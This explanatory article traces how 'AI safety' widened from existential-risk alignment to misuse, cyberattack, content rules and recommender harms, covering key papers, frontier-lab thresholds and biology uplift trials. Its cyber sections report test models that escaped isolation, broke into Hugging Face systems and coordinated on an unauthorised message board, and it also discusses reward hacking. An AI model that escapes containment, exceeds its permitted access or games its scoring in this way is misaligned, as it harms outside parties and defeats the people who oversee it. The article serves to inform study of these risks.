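# How "AI safety" came to cover misuse, cybersecurity, content policy and jobs, and what drove the change

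## Where the term came from and what it first covered

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, though people in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Around 2015, the term mostly referred to the work of a small community of researchers, funders and forum writers who feared that someone would one day build AI systems too capable to control. Governments, companies and journalists now also use it for cyberattacks, job losses, rules on what a chatbot may write, and tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons.

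Alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. The alignment community has worked on this problem since the 2000s, mainly out of concern about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its members most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. In misuse, the system does what its user asks and the user intends the harm, as when a criminal has a model write malicious code.

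AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, privacy and power in systems already in use, such as programs that sort job applications. Trust and safety is the work of technology company departments that write and enforce rules on content and user conduct. Safety engineering, which is much older than any of these, is the work of keeping the risk of harm from aircraft, reactors and other machines acceptably low. Its practitioners had a working definition of "safe" long before the first trained chatbots.

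### From friendly AI to Puerto Rico

An early name for the alignment community's subject was "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for superintelligent agents, far more capable than any human, that would reliably act on human values. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first line of work was friendly AI. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI as one of several existential risks. *The Future of AI* (2015), a Future of Life Institute attendee booklet from early that year, describes the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong as studying decision theory, the long-term potential of intelligent life, and ways to map humanity's "partially defined values" onto an artificial entity.

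The booklet belonged to a conference that brought this community together with mainstream computer scientists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce existential risk, held the conference, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers invited AI builders from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. They excluded the press and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the meeting without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The programme was already broad. The Future of Humanity Institute reported afterwards that Bostrom spoke on research into the safety of superintelligence and Michael Osborne presented his work on automation and employment. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment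 community wrote, a post titled *Slides online from The Future of AI* described the event as a sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

An open letter followed within days. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced it on 11 January as the work of over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". The announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, as the AI safety researchers. It lists the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and the founders of DeepMind separately. The label was therefore in use by January 2015, and it referred to the small group.

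The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not contain the word "safety". Its signatories, who soon numbered over 8,000, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quoted Elon Musk as having signed because "AI safety is important". Musk also gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's programme.

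### What the research priorities listed

The letter came with a longer document of nearly the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted. Its first few pages already cover jobs, weapons and hacking.

It opens with questions about the economy, including when and in what order jobs will be automated, how automation will affect the wages of less skilled workers and creative workers, and whether it will shift more income to the top. The remedies it lists for study range from apprenticeships and tax changes to a basic income. It then covers law and ethics, including the possibility that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of thanks. On autonomous weapons, the questions are whether they can comply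 with humanitarian law, whether a ban could define autonomy precisely enough to be enforced, and whether the weapons might make governments more willing to fight or cause accidental wars. Privacy is listed as a separate topic.

The computer science research falls under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted. Validity means making sure those were the right properties. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible can dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Security means preventing manipulation by outsiders, and the document called it probable that attackers would use machine learning in cyberattacks. Control means keeping meaningful human authority over a system once it is running.

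The second half of the document applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The alignment community's own problems appear here, including how to "align" the values of powerful systems with human ones, how to build "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and how to design systems that would not resist being switched off. The document also includes research on an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines, though it quotes an earlier expert panel that was sceptical of the idea. It argues that the chance of such systems only has to be non-negligible to justify spending money on this research, just as a non-negligible chance of a house fire justifies home insurance.

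The same research programme therefore included job losses, arms control and cyberattack alongside the loss of control over AI from the start. However, the drafters treated them as parts of "robust and beneficial" AI and never used the phrase "AI safety" in their text. The text also leaves out some of what the term now covers. It does not mention biological weapons, what chatbots may write, recommendation algorithms (the programs that choose which posts and videos each user sees) or discrimination by algorithms. Race and gender come up once, in a sentence about who might lose from automation.

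In a later version of the agenda, published in a journal as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added the question of whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for "oppressors or terrorists", which is a question about misuse. They also added a response to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously" contested.

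### One participant's account of the label

David Krueger, an AI researcher and longtime member of the alignment community who later became a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, recalls that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees the choice as an effort to make work on extinction risk respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash". His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. He thinks the effort partly succeeded but also diluted the term, which is why some researchers later promoted the narrower phrase "AI existential safety". A version of that phrase appears in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

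Krueger was recalling these events about a decade later, and he presents the motive as his own reading. He was at least close to the events, having given detailed feedback on the 2016 paper, according to its acknowledgements. The documents of 2015 support part of what he remembers. The organisers put self-driving cars and superintelligence into one programme, and they worried about how other AI researchers saw them. But CSER's announcement shows that the label already applied to the small group, so people around 2015 seem more likely to have extended an existing name than adopted a new one. The letter and its research priorities contain nothing about whether anyone did this as a deliberate strategy.

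The meaning of "alignment" changed in a similar way a few years later. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that the word originally meant the hard technical problem of making a system whose goals match one's own so well that one can safely delegate to it. Members of the community also used it for themselves and for any technical work to prevent extinction. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate or answer questions if the user phrased the prompt cleverly, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned models of its kind into usable products. After that, Krueger writes, many AI researchers took "alignment" to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want. By his account, neither "safety" nor "alignment" now reliably indicates a concern with extinction.

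### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Later writers treated "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as the standard list of such problems. In it, Amodei and five colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. The designer may know the right objective, but it takes too much time or money to check often. Or the objective may be right and the system may still learn badly, from too little data or from dangerous experiments.

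Five problems follow from this scheme, and the authors illustrate each with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
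- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase example shows the kind of research the paper proposed. A designer could never finish listing the objects the robot must not break, so the obvious general remedy is to penalize change itself. The penalty could be some measure of the distance, d(sᵢ, s₀), between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀, but the robot would then resist every change in the room, including those its human colleagues make. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted had the robot followed a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still. This removes the penalty for changes that would have happened anyway. But standing still is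 not always passive, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising an agent for having influence, as measured by its empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can steer what happens. This measure can understate an agent's influence. For example, an agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment.

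"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided the talk of extinction that had surrounded the subject. Public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents. The paper argued that one need not invoke these, and that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" that had so far done little with modern machine learning, and presented its own approach as likely to help against both short- and long-term risks. This gives some support to Krueger's reading, since the paper was clearly answering critics who found the subject speculative. There was also a practical reason for the approach, unrelated to reputation, which is that researchers can run experiments on a cleaning robot.

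*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) puts misuse, bias and jobs outside its scope. It expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but says its own subject is different. Near the end it lists six related topics, with a question for each: privacy, fairness, security (what an attacker can do to a machine-learning system), abuse (how to prevent people from using such a system to attack others), transparency (how to understand what complicated systems are doing) and policy, which includes the economic consequences. Most writers now call this kind of abuse "misuse".

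Amodei and colleagues equate reducing accident risk with what public discussions often call "AI safety", but they list the topics they exclude under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Readers could therefore take the paper as defining safety strictly or as inviting a wider definition, and later readers did both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still defined the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth. It then used the five problems to organise its discussion, although Amodei and colleagues had tried to do without such scenarios. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets the five problems beside a later list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who added the monitoring of AI systems and "systemic safety", including cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024),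 Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problem definitions with real cases and looked for the parts of each failure that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### Two places to start measuring

Krueger traces the term's spread starting from its use in the alignment community. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York start from safety engineering, and they count different topics as later additions. Their 2025 paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrows an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how concepts of harm gradually widen. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of harm, and vertical creep extends it to milder harm. Haslam's example is "bullying", which once meant intentional and repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It crept horizontally when people applied it to adults at work, and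 vertically when they applied it to acts that were neither intended nor repeated.

Fearnley and Habli find both horizontal and vertical creep in AI. A hiring program that disadvantages applicants because of their race or gender is an example of horizontal creep, because engineers did not traditionally treat discrimination as a safety issue. A chatbot that leaves its users anxious is an example of vertical creep, because engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as a safety issue, but not low mood.

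Fearnley and Habli judge whether the concept of AI safety has crept by starting from a definition dominant in industry, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the harms that count are those to human health, property and the environment. They chose this definition because many authors describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, because it is built into international standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, and because engineers broadly agree on what it means, whereas there is no such agreement about "safety" in AI. Relative to this definition, preventing human extinction by a superintelligent machine and preventing bias are both additions.

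| Subject | Measured from the alignment community | Measured from safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Newcomer | Original |
| Extinction through loss of control | Original | Newcomer |
| Biased hiring programs | Newcomer | Newcomer |
| Job losses | Newcomer | Newcomer |
| Chatbots that cause low mood or anxiety | Newcomer | Newcomer, as a milder degree of an original harm |

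The second row is the contentious one. Extinction would kill everybody, and death is the first harm safety engineers count, so one could say that extinction risk only takes the old concept to its limit. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, which no safety standard covers. That answer works for a future in which people survive without power over their own affairs. It is weaker for extinction itself, which is new in its scale and in how speculative its causes are.

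Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about superintelligence from the beginning, so the people who first called themselves AI safety researchers did not start from reactor standards and gradually move towards it. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that they are tracking both a change over time and a shift of context, from safety in general to AI safety in particular. Their argument holds for the word "safety", but as a history of the phrase "AI safety" it places superintelligence among the latest concerns when it was one of the earliest.

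Some of the early work on AI safety came from outside the alignment community. The 2015 research priorities quote the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. They wrote this six years before Yudkowsky's institute was founded, and they used "safe" in a sense familiar to engineers.

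## How biological weapons and cyberattacks came under AI safety

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, left out misuse because it was about accidents. In February 2017, AI safety researchers met specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism at a workshop in Oxford to discuss the harm people might deliberately cause with AI. A year later, Amodei and 25 others published a report on the subject, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence".

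*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) treated misuse and AI safety as separate subjects. It covered intentional harm, and described AI safety as an adjacent field that tries to make systems reliably do what their designers and users intend without unintended harm. It also left out mass unemployment and conflicts that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast, although Russell and colleagues had included jobs and accidental wars in their 2015 research priorities.

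*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* looked about five years ahead, and much of its argument was that AI could lower the cost of attacks by doing work that had required people. Spear phishing, in which a criminal researches each victim before sending a fraudulent email, fools a larger share of its targets than mass emails do, but the research limits how many people the criminal can reach. If AI did the research, the criminal could send tailored emails to far more people. Besides these digital attacks, the paper expected similar changes in physical attacks, for example with swarms of small drones, and in politics, through targeted propaganda, faked videos and surveillance. Biological weapons were not one of its three areas, but it mentioned biology as a field with relevant experience, since biologists already argued about how much to publish on experiments that make organisms more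 dangerous.

Some of their suggestions later became normal practice at AI companies. They recommended red-teaming, already common in computer security, in which experts play the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some findings before publishing them. They also suggested letting customers use a model as a service without giving them a copy, which would make misuse harder. But they warned that companies might cite misuse as a pretext for keeping something from competitors.

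### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI put some of this into practice in February 2019, when it declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about "malicious applications" such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage helped write the announcement and had also worked on the 2018 report.

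OpenAI first released a model about 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. In May it adopted what it called a staged release. It published a model roughly a quarter of the full size and shared larger ones with partners who would study the risks. The company said the delay would give people time to assess each model before a more capable one came out.

OpenAI also linked the decision to safety in its announcement. It quoted its charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case. The harms were spam and fake news, which had little to do with losing control of an AI system.

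The decision was controversial. The Gradient, an online magazine, published an essay titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of fast.ai, an AI teaching organisation, made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI had been wrong. It agreed with Brundage and colleagues that judging malicious uses requires people from several fields. OpenAI was also unsure of the decision and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Six months later it concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating, but it was judging its own experiment, and nobody could observe how much misuse the delay had prevented.

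### Expert red-teaming of GPT-4

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack and probe GPT-4 before its release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the fields of the more than 50 who took part, including alignment research, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, fairness, trust and safety at technology companies, economics, law and education. OpenAI reported their findings in a system card, a document that describes a released model's risks and how its developer tested it. The card describes false statements, hate speech, bias, weapons, privacy, cyberattacks and economic effects all as "safety challenges".

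The card also reports a test for loss of control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit from the alignment community, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that the model probably could not yet do so. The team that ran such tests later became an independent organisation, METR.

When expert red-teamers got an early version of GPT-4 to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, OpenAI used their findings to collect examples for training later versions to refuse. It then trained GPT-4 using a second copy of the model to classify its answers. The second copy received a user's request, GPT-4's answer and written criteria, and classified the answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a harmless reply. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones. By OpenAI's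 own measure, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor.

This use of training helps explain how misuse came to be grouped with alignment. Developers had adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer, to make models follow users' intentions. They now used the same method to make models refuse some requests. A safety team at an AI company could therefore use the same tools to work on two different problems, models failing to do what users intend and people using models to do harm.

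OpenAI said it chose the subjects for its 2023 system card from areas where earlier models had caused problems or where users showed growing interest. It acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The card's coverage therefore partly reflects which experts the company knew to ask.

### Capability thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied particular AI abilities to particular precautions (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic named two sources of this risk: misuse, for example by terrorists seeking biological weapons, and AI systems acting on their own against their designers' intentions.

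Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its 2023 models were at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could provide. A model would reach level 3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. It also described its work on misinformation, bias, toxic language and customer privacy as "other areas of AI safety", so by then it was using the term for nearly everything covered in the GPT-4 system card.

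Other developers followed, and by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced such frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Many of the measures were voluntary, and companies often did not explain how an ability would lead to real-world harm.

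OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one company decided which kinds of misuse to include. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and that is either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The spam that worried OpenAI in 2019 would not qualify. The frameworks brought misuse closer to the alignment community's original concern by selecting the kinds that could kill many people.

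The framework sets two levels, High and Critical:

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
| Precautions at High | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
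| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal |
| Precautions at Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |

Companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through six versions by April 2026. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported at the time. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

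### How a biological-risk test works

A test of biological risk begins with an assumption about who the attacker is. For OpenAI's High threshold, the attacker is a novice, meaning someone with basic training in a relevant subject but no experience of making weapons. For its Critical threshold, the attacker is an expert who wants to make a new kind of weapon. The choice matters because a model that greatly helps a novice may be of no use to an expert.

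Specialists then write the questions. For its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Together they wrote questions about each main stage of creating a biological threat, and detailed marking schemes for the answers.

The testers also need a comparison group, because a correct answer means little if anyone could have found it with a search engine. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The version trained not to refuse shows how much the model could help an attacker who got past its refusals. A model's "uplift" is the difference in scores between people who use it and people who have only the internet.

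Finally, OpenAI compares the uplift and its other evidence with its threshold. If it judges that a model has reached High in biology, it must put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release. These might include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI has to use discretion, because the threshold requires "meaningful" help without giving a number.

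Language models can greatly improve novices' scores on written biology tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold, while the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, because much of that work depends on manual and visual skills that people usually learn by watching someone else.

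### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect carries over. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

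Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the study's advisory board but no authority over its design.

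Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that the models hurt performance. The group with models usually did somewhat better on individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even there it fell just short of statistical significance.

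Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high, although the analysis put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. People with models also got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without them completed the step.

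The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. If the models of mid-2025 had made this work easy for beginners, many more than four people would have finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

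The participants' behaviour suggests why the laboratory results differ from the written ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Over the weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

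A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, but might also have more skill, more time or a newer model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and companies have since replaced the models in the trial several times. They also note that nobody has agreed how much uplift for novices counts as meaningful. Two people could accept the estimate of 1.4 and still disagree about whether a model with that effect had crossed OpenAI's High threshold.

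### Testing for cyberattack

Cyber tests don't need human volunteers. Laboratory work in biology requires someone to handle the equipment, but a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, so testers can let it attack a network built for the purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, the government testing body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, used a simulated 32-step network attack in the tests it reported in April and May 2026. Breaking an attack into steps lets testers see how far a model gets when it fails to finish. As with the biology trial, a simulation leaves out part of the difficulty, since a real company's security staff may notice an intruder and respond.

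OpenAI's cyberattack ratings rose from High to Critical in about seven months. In February 2026, it launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first it treated as High for cyberattack. The model's system card described this as a precaution. OpenAI also rated the later GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra as its first model at that level.

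The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A defender of the company could argue that the old framework had left the safeguards for later and that OpenAI was now supplying them. A critic could answer that the company was revising its rules just as they began to restrict it.

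### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks, as is normal in a test of ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI then investigated and found that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

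No user had asked for this attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that act over many steps without supervision) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

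METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This resembles reward hacking, as in the 2016 paper's example of a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, because in both cases the system focuses on how people measure its performance and neglects the task they intended. METR's investigation was brief, and its conclusion is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did. People had also given the models offensive tasks and made them less likely to refuse, so the incident does not show that models in ordinary use would attack outsiders unprompted.

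Even so, it undermined the distinction that Brundage and colleagues had drawn in 2018, which assigned unintended harm to AI safety and intended attacks to the study of misuse. Here the harm was an attack, but no person intended it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) had proposed a similar division, with safety covering accidental failures and security covering deliberate adversaries. By those definitions, OpenAI had a safety failure, since its systems caused harm that it did not intend. But Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other break-in, and a security team cannot easily tell whether a human criminal or a misaligned agent is behind an intrusion.

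Security specialists were noticing the same overlap. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which security projects would be most worthwhile. Their ten most cost-effective projects include studying how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that runs it. OpenAI had also seen the connection before the incident, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to escape monitoring could prevent the company from tracking any other risk. For this reason, the framework's High level for cyberattack requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse.

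The incident also led to a dispute about the thresholds. One expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had already reached Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. But the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It later named Astra, which had no part in the attack, as its first Critical model, which implied that the models involved had not reached that level. Its spokesperson did call the incident "an important moment for AI safety", although a reader in 2018 would have expected a cyberattack to come under security.

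In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment. Later tests suggested that the problem extended beyond the July models. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

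AI companies now routinely assess the risks of misuse and misalignment together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, evaluates both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

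## How content policy, recommendation algorithms and users' wellbeing came in

Trust and safety specialists were among the outside experts who tested GPT-4 in 2022. Their profession had used the word "safety", independently of the alignment community, since the late 1990s, when it meant protecting people from dishonest sellers on auction sites. Recommendation algorithms and then chatbots later brought the two groups together, as companies turned their rules about content into goals for a machine to learn.

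### From online auctions to content rules

In 1999 the auction site eBay announced a "trust and safety program" that included customer support and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that "trust" meant users' trust in each other and in the company, while "safety" meant keeping them safe.

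In *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (2026), Tomás Guarna uses internal company documents to study why eBay adopted the phrase "Trust and Safety". eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted members to police one another, while its later chief executive, Meg Whitman, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central rules. Guarna argues that the phrase helped reconcile the two approaches because the company could present its control over users as protection for them. Other large platforms then took up the idea.

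The first trust and safety teams dealt with fraud, phishing, spam, trolling and malware. Once social media had filled with users' own posts, the teams also wrote rules on hate speech, harassment and misinformation and built tools to enforce them. Many of those tools used machine learning, so trust and safety staff were working with AI long before making AI safe became part of their job.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has argued that this work was AI safety all along. She told Semafor that academic researchers, and then trust and safety teams, were the first to define the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and that they defined it broadly. But the same article, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), reports that people working on bias and surveillance had until recently seen themselves as belonging to entirely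 separate fields. Nelson is right that the work is old, but the people doing it mostly called it something else.

The fields of trust and safety and "responsible AI", a common company name for work on AI ethics, had not fully merged even by 2025. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) found that the two still differed in their terminology, training and lists of harms.

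### Recommendation algorithms as an alignment problem

Trust and safety teams already had to deal with the content that recommendation algorithms spread. The alignment community saw the same algorithms, which billions of people used, as a real-world example of a machine optimizing for the wrong objective.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they already like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the algorithm would learn to push users towards extremes, although nobody had programmed it to. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

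The argument depends on how far ahead the algorithm plans. An algorithm that only chooses the item a user is most likely to click next has no incentive to change that user, although it may do so by accident. One that maximises engagement over months does have that incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a fourth co-author, simulates both kinds. The long-term algorithm drove its simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and the short-term one did so to a lesser degree.

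They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Write uₜ for a user's preferences at time t and xₜ for the item the user chooses, both as lists of numbers, so that the product xₜ·uₜ gives the value of the item to that user. Let sₜ be the preferences the user would have had under some trusted baseline, such as random recommendations. The measure is then

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ],

where E means the average over chance outcomes. D is large when people value what they watch only because the algorithm has changed them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used a similar baseline for the robot and the vase. In the simulation, an algorithm that paid a penalty for large shifts avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

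However, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They were much more cautious than Russell, whose book had described the political damage as already done.

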